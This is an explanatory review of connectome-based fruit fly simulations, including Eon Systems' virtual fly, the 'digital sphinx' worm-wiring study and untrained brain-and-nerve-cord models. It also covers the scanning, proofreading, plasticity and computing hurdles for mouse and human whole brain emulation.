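In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The company's video shows a virtual fly that follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company built the simulation from published parts.

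The simulation runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. At each step, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and converts the firing of a few output neurons into movement commands. It then moves the body, which changes what the fly senses at the next step. The brain model is by Shiu and colleagues, and the body is NeuroMechFly, which other researchers made from an X-ray scan of a fly. The body has 87 joints, and physics software calculates the forces on them.

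A real fly's brain controls the legs through descending neurons, which carry commands to the nerve cord, where other circuits turn them into steps. The FlyWire map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, so Eon reads the activity of a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and passes it to software controllers trained to imitate the movements of real flies. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and other descending neurons start grooming. MN9 triggers feeding.

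| Link in the loop | What Eon used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Food or dust to sensory neurons | Taste and touch neurons in the map | Connectome, with firing rates set by hand |
| Images to visual neurons | The motion model by Lappalainen and colleagues | Connectome and training on a motion task |
| Sensory neurons to descending neurons | The brain model by Shiu and colleagues | Connectome, with one tuned number |
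| Descending neurons to commands | A few neurons with known roles | Earlier experiments, with conversions set by hand |
| Commands to leg movements | NeuroMechFly's controllers, slightly modified | Training on the movements of real flies |

Eon Systems compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, whose positions let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. In this analogy, the brain model is the driver and determines when the fly turns, stops, grooms or eats, while the trained controllers are the car and produce the steps that make the video so convincing. Shiu and colleagues had already obtained the feeding and grooming responses without a body. Eon calls the visual system "decorative" because it has so far had little effect on what the fly does.

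Eon did not report a comparison with a shuffled connectome, so readers can't tell how much the fly's own wiring mattered. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 brain model and now heads engineering at Eon, agreed that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model. In its write-up, Eon also warns against taking the result as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

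### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a convincing walk proves little. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly, whose body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how fast these change. They mixed the sensor signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or movement. An artificial neural network then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 simulated motors that move the fly's six legs.

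The team trained only this last network, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements, receives a reward that depends on the result, and adjusts the network to increase the reward. The aim was to match the joint movements of real walking flies. The worm's connections and the properties of its neurons stayed fixed.

The trained model walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. Worms have no legs and move by wriggling, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has in its whole nervous system. The activity of the worm's neurons rose and fell in regular cycles because the leg sensors sent them similar input with every step. Brunton and colleagues argue that the worm's network merely supplied a rich mixture of signals, which the trained network could combine into the commands it needed, and that a randomly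 connected network would have done just as well. If a worm's network can be used to make a simulated fly walk as convincingly as a fly's network can, then an observer cannot tell from the walking which one the model contains.

Three reviewers, whose comments the journal eLife published with the paper, welcomed the warning but found gaps in the argument. One noted that the team had not tested a random or shuffled network, although its explanation depended on one. This gap weakens the explanation more than the warning, because a worm's brain is the wrong brain for a fly, whatever made it work. Two reviewers noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm but might do worse at a task like visual navigation. One of them therefore doubted the paper's claim that the model was "scientifically meaningless".

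The same reviewer also asked whether, if the team had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, anyone could have told from the trained model itself whether it was meaningful. Brunton and colleagues knew that their model was wrong because they had deliberately built it that way, an advantage most modellers do not have.

The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly in how the brain controls the body. The sphinx's trained network converts the activity of worm neurons directly into leg forces, whereas Eon's brain model sends simple commands through neurons with known roles. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but the company's own description mentions only controllers trained by imitation, with the links to the brain set by hand. One reviewer said that Brunton and colleagues had to argue against "an undefined target", since Eon had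 released no paper or code with its claims. The sphinx undermines the use of the leg movements in Eon's video as evidence about the brain, but it is less relevant to whether the brain model triggered turning, grooming and eating at the right moments.

### Fly brains playing video games

Many more people began building simulated flies after the release of MaleCNS on 3 September 2026. Within a week, Gizmodo (2026) reported on a fly brain that played the shooting game Doom. The project's developer, Alex Wormuth, said the program stimulates sensory neurons with each frame of the game and maps neural activity to the controls. When the player takes damage, it stimulates two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. In Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. Another user said that all 166,700 neurons were running inside Minecraft and driving a fly's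 movement.

Simulating that many neurons is no longer difficult. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's technical account of a small walking robot controlled by MaleCNS, reports that the simulation runs at about 1.5 times real-time speed on a consumer graphics card. Getting a signal all the way from the eye to the muscles is much harder, and Mineault calls it "a research-grade problem" for an intact connectome. The Beat Saber program, for example, made little use of the game's images.

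One reason, according to *Fly Rig Anatomy*, is that a simple spiking model cannot reproduce the non-spiking cells at the start of the fly's visual pathway. In the robot's simulation, signals from the light-sensing cells died out at an early stage called the medulla, and neurons further along fired about 0.9 times a second whatever the image. To overcome this, the Doom program adds a constant 12 millivolts to neurons just before the medulla, although 7 millivolts is enough to bring a resting neuron to threshold. The Mario program adds background input and noise to every neuron. The Doom developer noted that the program's biological outputs stayed silent in response to images despite the added voltage.

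The robot's builder bypassed the silent stages by using ordinary computer-vision software to detect motion in a webcam picture and stimulate the fly's motion-detecting neurons, T4 and T5, directly. Once software had done this early visual processing, the map could route visual information sensibly. Stimulating the detectors for front-to-back motion in both eyes made the left DNa02 steering neuron fire 26 times a second and the right one twice a second. Stimulating the detectors for approaching objects made the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers escape, fire 132 times a second.

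Playing a game would be a poor test of emulation even if the whole visual pathway worked. A fly has no neurons for pressing Doom's buttons, so the developer has to choose which neurons operate which controls, and no recording from a living fly could show that the choice is right. The demonstrations show that anyone can now download and run a fly's wiring, but they are not evidence that the network behaves like a fly.

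### An untrained brain and nerve cord

One way to avoid the sphinx's problem is to train nothing. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using BANC, the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. Their network has 172,433 neurons and uses the equations and values of Shiu and colleagues unchanged.

They first tested the network without a body by stimulating 15 pathways with known roles in living flies. They wrote down the criteria for success beforehand. To count as a success, a pathway also had to fail in a null model, a randomised network that keeps chosen properties of the original. Their null model used degree-preserving rewiring, which shuffles each neuron's partners but keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections the same.

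Seven of the 15 tests passed. Sugar activated MN9 and bitter tastes suppressed it, neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre in two separate tests, and a grooming neuron activated the front legs. The other two successful tests were of steering pathways. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the synapses onto their target. The giant fibre, for example, makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neurons for the jump muscles, about 0.5% of their input, and could not activate them. In a living fly, gap junctions also link these cells. The pathway worked once the team represented the gap junctions by adding a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

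The two steering results are weaker than a pass suggests. To pass, a neuron on one side had to send more activity to the legs on that side. In the simulated body, this lengthens the steps on that side and turns the fly away from it, but a real fly turns towards the side of the active neuron. In a real fly, the steering neuron DNa02 shortens the strides on its own side. The model cannot reproduce this when the leg neurons are silent, because there is no activity to reduce. When the team gave every neuron random background input, DNa02 did reduce activity on its own side, but the effect fell just short of the threshold they had set.

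Minnick and colleagues then placed the network in NeuroMechFly and tested 20 simulated flies, each with its own random input, in nine arenas with a total of 32 odour sources behind walls. Flies with the intact network reached 95% of the sources, and those with the rewired network reached 18%. The team also recorded the leg commands and replayed them from a start rotated by 30 degrees, instead of using the network's output. Flies with replayed commands reached only 2% of the sources, so the earlier success depended on responding to the surroundings.

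The response, however, came mainly from a rule that the team had written by hand. The rule compares the smell on the left and right and produces a number e between −1 and 1. From the network it takes only the "valence" v, which is the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance, divided by a constant. When v is positive, the rule shortens the steps on the side with the stronger smell by multiplying them by this factor:

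1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

The valence averaged 1.41 in the intact network and 0.11 in the rewired one. If |e| is 0.5, the intact fly's steps on the smellier side shrink to 44% of their length, and it turns sharply towards the source. The rewired fly's steps shrink only to 96%, so it walks almost straight past. The rule determines where the smell is, and the network only sets how strongly the fly turns. The network's contribution hardly changed, with the output neurons averaging between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per step in each of the 180 intact runs.

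Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show that the connectome computes the turn. In November, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, tested the point by rebuilding their simulation from the published description. The rebuilt version reached fewer sources than the original, missing a target for accuracy that Muñoz Arias had set in advance, but the intact network again did far better than the rewired one. Muñoz Arias then replaced the network's valence with a constant value of 1:

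| Sources reached out of 32 | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias's rebuild | Rebuild with valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Rewired network | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 | |

When Muñoz Arias replaced the brain's output with a constant, all three networks navigated about equally well. When he switched off the odour rule instead, the intact fly reached 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. Shuffling the wiring had ruined navigation because it reduced one number, and any network that produced a large enough number could have navigated. In MaleCNS, where Muñoz Arias scaled the valence separately for each network, the rewired flies reached more sources than the intact ones, 23.6 compared with 19.7.

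### Reflexes without coordination

Muñoz Arias also ran simulations of both BANC and MaleCNS with no hand-written odour rule and labelled every part that did not come from the wiring. Several null models show what each behaviour depends on. Some shuffle each neuron's partners across the whole nervous system, others shuffle them only among neurons of the same type, and another keeps the partners but shuffles the synapse counts.

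| Behaviour | Result | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to sugar on the mouthparts | Worked in both flies, in all 5 runs each | Shuffling partners across the nervous system or shuffling synapse counts nearly silenced MN9, but shuffling within cell types did not |
| Resisting a push on a leg joint | Worked in both, more weakly in BANC | Usually outside the range of all the shuffled networks |
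| Rhythm in single legs | Only in a non-spiking version, in about five legs in MaleCNS and three in BANC | Shuffling synapse counts abolished it |
| Signal to take off when an object approaches | Worked in MaleCNS only | Shuffling within cell types did not abolish it |
| Setting the power of the wingbeat | Worked in both | Shuffling synapse counts halved the effect |
| Standing and walking on six legs | Failed in both | |
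| Staying upright in flight | Failed | |
| Walking towards a smell | Failed in both | Replayed commands did as well |

The feeding result suggests that some reflexes depend more on which types of neuron connect, and how strongly, than on each cell's exact partners. If so, a map of a typical fly would be enough to reproduce them. Some other comparisons are less secure, because Muñoz Arias often made only five shuffled networks of each kind. The real network would rank highest or lowest of the six by chance a third of the time, so one such result is only weak evidence.

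The resistance reflex is the clearest success in a moving body. When something pushed a leg joint, sensors in the leg activated the muscles that oppose the push. The joint gave way 27% less in MaleCNS and 12% less in BANC than with the leg motors switched off. The reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated muscles and motors, so it did not depend on one particular model of the body. But Muñoz Arias guessed that the sensors could fire up to 200 times a second, and the reflex did not appear when the limit was 100.

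The simulated nervous system never produced coordinated movement. It could not hold the body up, and when the fly tried to walk, it moved one or two legs at a time and tipped over. In the air, it tilted past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. A trained flight controller stabilised its flight, and the connectome could then steer it. For example, stimulating the descending neuron DNa04 turned either fly towards that neuron's side at about 400 degrees a second. As in Eon's fly, the wiring provided the commands and a trained program provided the coordination.

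Muñoz Arias considers several reasons for the failures. Synapse counts may be too rough a guide to connection strength. The model also lacks plasticity, most gap junctions and the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits. The simulated body may also differ too much from a real one. In flight, for instance, the simulated body's rotation slowed by half in about half a wingbeat, compared with about two wingbeats in real flies.

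There is stronger evidence that missing gap junctions make neurons in the simulated fly's smell circuits keep firing when they should stop. The robot's builder found that about 410 neurons there fired 400 times a second once anything set them off, and never stopped. Minnick and colleagues found that two thirds of the mushroom body's main neurons kept firing after the smell had gone. In Muñoz Arias's version of BANC, about 7,900 neurons kept one another active until Muñoz Arias removed one set of connections and corrected the sign of a neuron called APL. In a living fly, certain neurons in these circuits excite their neighbours largely through gap junctions, but the simulations treat those neurons' chemical synapses as powerful excitation instead. Since the same fault appeared in three projects and two animals, it probably comes from the way all three projects interpret the wiring.

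Modelers' choices affect the results of even untrained models. Muñoz Arias had to lower the strength per synapse from 0.275 to 0.18 millivolts in MaleCNS to keep the model's responses to sugar selective. In BANC, both Muñoz Arias and Minnick and colleagues set the strength to 0.275 millivolts and stimulated the sugar neurons 200 times a second. MN9 fired about 20 times a second in Muñoz Arias's network and 1.9 times a second in Minnick and colleagues'. The two networks came from the same animal, but one included 41.8 million synapses and the other 35.7 million.

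### Telling an emulation from a puppet

A convincing emulation should produce a behaviour that no part of it learned by imitation, and each behaviour has to be judged separately. Eon's fly walks using trained leg controllers, so its gait isn't evidence that emulation works, but its choice of when to eat could still be. Tuning a model can also weaken the evidence, though to a lesser degree. Shiu and colleagues tuned their model on MN9's response to sugar, so that response is a weaker test than the effects of bitter tastes or of silencing a neuron.

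The behaviour should also fail when the wiring is shuffled, and the experimenter has to check why it failed. Muñoz Arias's rebuild shows how to do this. Replacing the network's output with a constant tests whether the behaviour needed the network or only a fixed value, and replaying old commands tests whether the fly was using its senses. Shuffling the wiring at several levels shows how much detail the behaviour requires. A reflex that depends only on the connections between cell types can be part of a good partial emulation, one that captures some working parts of a brain, but it cannot show that a model has captured what distinguishes one fly from another.

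Zanichelli and colleagues propose switching chosen neurons on or off, which is the hardest test for a puppet to pass. In a real emulation, removing a particular neuron should disturb the same behaviour as removing it from the animal, and leave other behaviours unchanged. The sphinx's worm neurons have no counterparts in a fly, so an experimenter has no matching neurons to silence in the animal. The test also offers an answer to the reviewer who asked how anyone could recognise a meaningless model without knowing in advance that it was meaningless.

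Gizem Özdil and colleagues ran a test of this kind on antennal grooming, described in the Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly*. They used a connectome-based model to narrow hundreds of neurons to ten types likely to coordinate the movements. They then tested one type, c23, in living flies and confirmed that it helps by suppressing competing movements.

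The whole-nervous-system models make similar predictions that experimenters could check. Minnick and colleagues predict that DNa01 and DNa02 can steer a fly only while its leg circuits are already active. In Muñoz Arias's MaleCNS simulation, signals from the halteres, the fly's balance organs, were enough to drive the flight muscles. Removing three groups of relay neurons cut the firing of one set of flight motor neurons by 31% and stopped the wings in two of three runs. Muñoz Arias leaves experimenters to test whether living flies use this pathway.

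## How far is a mouse or human connectome from an emulation?

The fly simulations all started from a finished map. No such map exists for the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, or the human brain, which has about 86 billion. To emulate either one, researchers would need a scan of the whole brain, rules for how its neurons and synapses behave, and a computer large enough to run the result. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares scanning the brain to reading the weights of an artificial neural network, and modelling its neurons and synapses to knowing how the network computes and learns. Researchers can now estimate roughly what a scan would cost, and the largest computer clusters may be big enough, but nobody knows the rules by which a mammal's synapses change over hours and days.

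### Imaging a whole brain

Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes. The fastest of these split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan neighbouring patches of tissue at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues put their sustained speed at 100 to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime and changes of sample. A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel, in this case a cube 10 nanometres across. There are 10^15 of them in a cubic millimetre, so a mouse brain of roughly 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17. At the higher speed, one microscope would need:

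5 × 10^17 / (2 × 10^8 per second) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years

Twenty microscopes could therefore scan a mouse brain in four years, or in eight at the lower speed. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times larger and would need about 190,000 years of microscope time. Each microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. The LessWrong essay puts the cost of scanning a human brain this way at around $100 billion.

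The main alternative is expansion microscopy. Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) showed that it can work for connectomics. Using a method called LICONN, they expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and traced its neurons in images from a standard confocal microscope. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours, so one microscope running all year would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres. That is nearly five times slower than the best electron microscope, but a confocal microscope costs only a few hundred thousand dollars.

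A faster light microscope could make up the difference. One called ExA-SPIM collects 946 million voxels a second, 56 times as many as LICONN, and costs $175,000 to $250,000. It has only worked with less expanded tissue, where it resolves details of about 250 nanometres, far too coarse for tracing every neuron. The last row of this table assumes that engineers can combine its speed with LICONN's resolution:

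| Method | Voxels per second | Microscope-years for a mouse | Microscope-years for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 200 million | 80 | 190,000 |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 17 million | 370 | 900,000 |
| LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed, not yet built | 946 million | 7 | 16,000 |

With the combined method, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. They would cost about $4 billion at the top of ExA-SPIM's price range, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the parts alone would cost $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion. The chemistry also has to work on larger pieces of tissue. A project funded by a US grant listed on HigherGov will test whether LICONN can expand pieces larger than a cubic millimetre, about ten times the current limit. A human brain would have to be cut into more than a million such pieces, which together would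 swell to about five cubic metres.

Expansion microscopy also has the advantage of showing where specific proteins are. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and another that marks gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of glial cell. The lack of such information limited the fly simulations. Labelling more proteins can require more rounds of staining and imaging, which adds to the cost. But leaving one out could be worse, because scanning destroys the brain, so nobody could later label a protein that turned out to matter.

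Storing the images would be expensive but possible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte, or a million terabytes. A human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, and would bring the human total down to about 20 exabytes.

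### Proofreading in 2026

Until recently, proofreading looked like the main obstacle to a mouse connectome. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years, according to Schons. E11 Bio (2024) adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer. It says proofreading is more than 95% of the total, but by its own figures the share is about 86% to 95%.

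The Wellcome estimate comes to between $100 and $300 per neuron for 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give about $400 for a pyramidal neuron of the cortex, based on 40 hours of work at $10 an hour. But pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace, and about three quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are much smaller.

In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that could remove most of this cost. It generates many possible ways of joining a neuron's fragments, then uses a second network to check whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. Schons gives its proofreading speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If people could keep up that speed across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, and cost about $75 million at $10 an hour. PATHFINDER's makers report that it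 speeds up proofreading 84-fold, so the same work without it would cost about $6.2 billion, close to the lower Wellcome estimate.

If that speed held for a whole brain, proofreading would cost less than imaging. But the 84-fold gain came from high-quality images of a small sample. Missing sections and poor alignment cause many tracing errors, and both become harder to avoid over years of continuous cutting and imaging.

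E11 Bio hopes to avoid much of the proofreading by labelling neurons with protein barcodes. In its PRISM method, viruses deliver up to 18 marker proteins to neurons in varying combinations. This made automatic tracing eight times more accurate in a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. If each protein is either present or absent, 18 proteins give 262,144 combinations, so about 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each one. The software would have to use their positions to tell them apart. Getting the proteins into every cell is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells.

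Nobody has yet used either method to finish a large mammalian sample. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 axons in the MICrONS cubic millimetre, about 2% of its neurons. The original release of the human sample had 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000, and each took more than 3.5 hours to correct. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours.

The largest current mouse projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, about a fiftieth of the brain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began funding them in 2023 through its BRAIN CONNECTS programme. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024) describes the Harvard-led project, which is mapping the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two mouse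 connectomics grants, worth more than $4 million in total, as part of its cuts to Harvard. That September, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that the Harvard project's technical work seemed to be continuing without NIH money.

The Allen Institute in Seattle leads the other project, whose grant runs until August 2028 (NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, 2024). The NIH has since invited new proposals, due in July 2026 and February 2027 (NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*). Because the current projects cover only a small part of the brain, a complete mouse connectome is unlikely before the 2030s.

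### From milliseconds to weeks

A perfect mouse connectome would still need rules to run it. These rules have to cover processes on very different timescales, and in general the slower ones are less well understood:

| Timescale | What changes | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Well-tested equations, but nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs |
| Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use | Simple models fit recordings well |
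| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken for a long time | Models fit laboratory experiments but may fail on natural activity |
| Days to weeks | Neurons form new synapses and remove old ones | Little is known about the rules |

For the fastest processes, modellers mainly have to choose how much detail to include. The fly simulations use simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Hodgkin–Huxley models, developed in 1952, also calculate how ion channels open and close. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into connected pieces, so that a branch can respond separately from the cell body.

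On the next timescale, in a widely used model by Tsodyks and Markram, each synapse has a store of resources that spikes use up and that refills over time. If each spike uses half of what is left, a second spike that arrives before the store has had time to refill has half the effect of the first. The synapse recovers within seconds, so this kind of plasticity leaves no lasting memory.

Lasting memories are thought to depend on slower changes. In one common model, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires up to tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. This rule leaves out the effects of high firing rates and bursts of spikes. More detailed models add the flow of calcium into the cell. The evidence for all these models comes mostly from experiments in which researchers stimulate neurons in set patterns, and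 nobody knows whether the models also describe how a mouse learns a maze.

To find the real rule, researchers would have to measure the same synapses before and after a change, and record the activity in between. Electron and expansion microscopy can't do this because both require dead tissue. Scanning a second mouse after it has learned the maze would not help either, because its synapses would have differed from the first mouse's even before training. Researchers can repeatedly measure living neurons in a dish, but those neurons lack the normal signals of a brain.

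The missing rules are one reason most current models are frozen emulations, whose synapses do not change in the long term. A frozen emulation can respond to what it senses and may hold information in its activity for seconds or minutes, but it can't learn or form lasting memories. The fly models of Shiu and colleagues and of Minnick and colleagues have this limit, as does BAAIWorm, a simulated worm that moves in a virtual environment. The limit matters little for testing a reflex. But Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal brain emulation to have full plasticity, including the growth and removal of connections, so a frozen model of a mouse would not meet their definition.

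The LessWrong essay argues that an emulation's learning rules would have to be quite accurate. Benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, and lack of sleep both impair memory formation, while patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The essay concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably stay coherent but drift away from the original person, as if on a long course of drugs. The effects of sedatives and sleep loss are good evidence that molecular details affect learning, but they don't show how accurate the rules must be, especially for an emulation of a typical mouse, which would not have to preserve any individual's personality.

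It also proposes a way to measure the rules. Researchers would grow neurons of known types, stimulate them for a set time, then fix them and examine their molecules. According to its appendices, which the AI model Claude mostly wrote, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Every new brain would need its own scan, but researchers might have to do most of this work only once, because the rules probably vary less between individuals than the wiring does.

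### Recordings and the MICrONS dataset

Recording neurons in a living animal can help set a model's values, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulated networks showed. In a mouse, light scatters too much for microscopes to resolve individual neurons more than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres deep. The largest recordings measure up to a million neurons near the surface twice a second, for a total of up to two million measurements a second. Measuring all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second, about 7,000 times as many.

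Researchers do not expect to close this gap soon. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the gap is widening as connectomes grow faster than recordings. A model of a whole mouse brain would therefore have to infer most neurons' properties from their structure and molecules. Holler and colleagues (2021) found some evidence that this can work. They recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger.

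MICrONS is the best dataset for testing such predictions at scale in a mammal. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, funded it partly to improve machine learning. The team recorded activity from the dataset's 75,000 neurons in 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days, and the proofread axons already provide more than 500,000 verified connections.

The dataset's recordings cover only excitatory neurons and sample them 6 to 10 times a second, too slowly to show every spike. Its wiring map covers about 0.2% of the brain, so many of the inputs to these neurons come from cells outside the map.

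The models of mouse vision that appear most accurate do not use wiring data. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching natural films. One part of the network uses the film and the pupil's position to estimate what reaches the retina, and another tracks behaviour such as running speed. A shared core combines these signals, and a final part uses the core's output to predict the activity of each recorded neuron.

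The team trained the core on eight mice. To model a new mouse, they kept that core and retrained only the parts around it, which worked better than training a separate network from scratch for each animal. The model predicted how neurons would respond to images it had not been trained on, and its simulated neurons responded most strongly to particular orientations and positions, as the real ones did.

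The model's accuracy comes entirely from recordings. The units in its core are not matched to real cells, so researchers can't silence a particular neuron in the model and compare the result with silencing the same neuron in the animal. The model also needs recordings from each new mouse, which can't be made once the brain has been preserved and scanned. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, it simulates responses but does not emulate the circuit that produces them.

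Models built from anatomy have had mixed success. Billeh and colleagues (2020) simulated about 52,000 detailed neurons of mouse visual cortex, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They estimated the connections from many experiments, because they had no complete map, and adjusted them until the model's firing matched recordings. Some of the model's predictions about wiring later proved correct. But Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) found that the model got the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex wrong. To correct this, they had to change its connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

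Researchers could test how much wiring improves predictions by giving the same program recordings alone, then recordings plus a connectome. ZAPBench, a test based on two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, should soon make this comparison possible. Models currently predict the next 30 seconds of activity from past recordings, but the same fish's connectome is being produced.

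### Computing power

For a human emulation, the usual starting point is about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. The LessWrong essay derives this from the *Data Repository* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026). The calculation assumes neurons with five compartments and synapses with short-term plasticity. The program updates every synapse 10,000 times per simulated second, and each update takes about eight operations, so one synapse costs 80,000 operations a second. A neuron costs 3.45 million:

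Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 = 1.36 × 10^19

Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 = 0.03 × 10^19

The total is about 1.39 × 10^19 operations a second, and synapses account for 98% of it. Zanichelli and colleagues compare this with Colossus, an AI cluster that started with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. The essay objects that the chips reach this speed only when multiplying dense tables of numbers. Brain simulations are too irregular for that, so they would have to run on the chips' slower circuits and would need about 209,000 chips.

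Moving the data is an even bigger problem. At 16 bytes per synapse, the emulation needs 2.7 petabytes of memory, which would fit on 34,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. But reading all of it 10,000 times a second would take about nine million chips.

An event-driven simulation avoids most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, and handling a spike takes about 100 operations, each synapse needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. Total computation falls only about 40-fold, because the program must still update the neurons continuously. The number of chips then depends mainly on memory. The essay's central estimate is 20,000 H100s, costing about $40,000 an hour. This includes extra memory for long-term plasticity, but assumes the program can delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in an emulation. Schons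 also arrives at about 20,000 chips, but for much simpler neurons.

The figure of 1.4 × 10^19 omits neuromodulators, glia and the work of fitting the model to data. It also leaves out long-term plasticity, so it describes an emulation whose synapses undergo no lasting change. The essay estimates that including long-term plasticity would roughly double the computing, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much detail an emulation needs. Some neuron models, for example, have hundreds of compartments instead of five. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation gave a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on what an emulation has to include, which neuroscientists have still not settled.

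Emulating a mouse brain would take far less computation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, or roughly 2.3 × 10^11 in a whole mouse brain. At 80,000 operations per second for each synapse, an emulation would need about 1.8 × 10^16 operations per second, which a few hundred H100s could handle. Zanichelli and colleagues' own figure for the mouse is only 10^14, apparently because they counted neurons without their synapses.

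Supercomputers have run networks of roughly the right size. A team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. In November 2025 the Allen Institute announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (Dueweke (2025)). Both teams estimated the wiring because no synapse-level map of a whole mouse or human brain exists.

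The Fudan team inferred its model's connections from brain scans about a million times too coarse to show individual cells, then tuned the model to match recorded brain activity. The model's output correlated with that activity at 0.75 across the cortex. A model with largely guessed connections can evidently match coarse measurements quite well, so such a match is weak evidence that the connections are right.

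### Published timelines

Small animals come first in the forecasts. Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, in three to eight years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says this could happen within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most. Schons estimates that, if this works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the emulations could arrive ten years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for the human.

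These dates depend on funding that nobody has committed and on nearly automatic proofreading. They also assume that researchers will learn to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules. The human estimate assumes cheaper scanning as well. In the same essay, Schons calculates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment, several times the price given for the whole emulation. The emulated brain would be a generic one assembled from many individuals, without any one person's memories.

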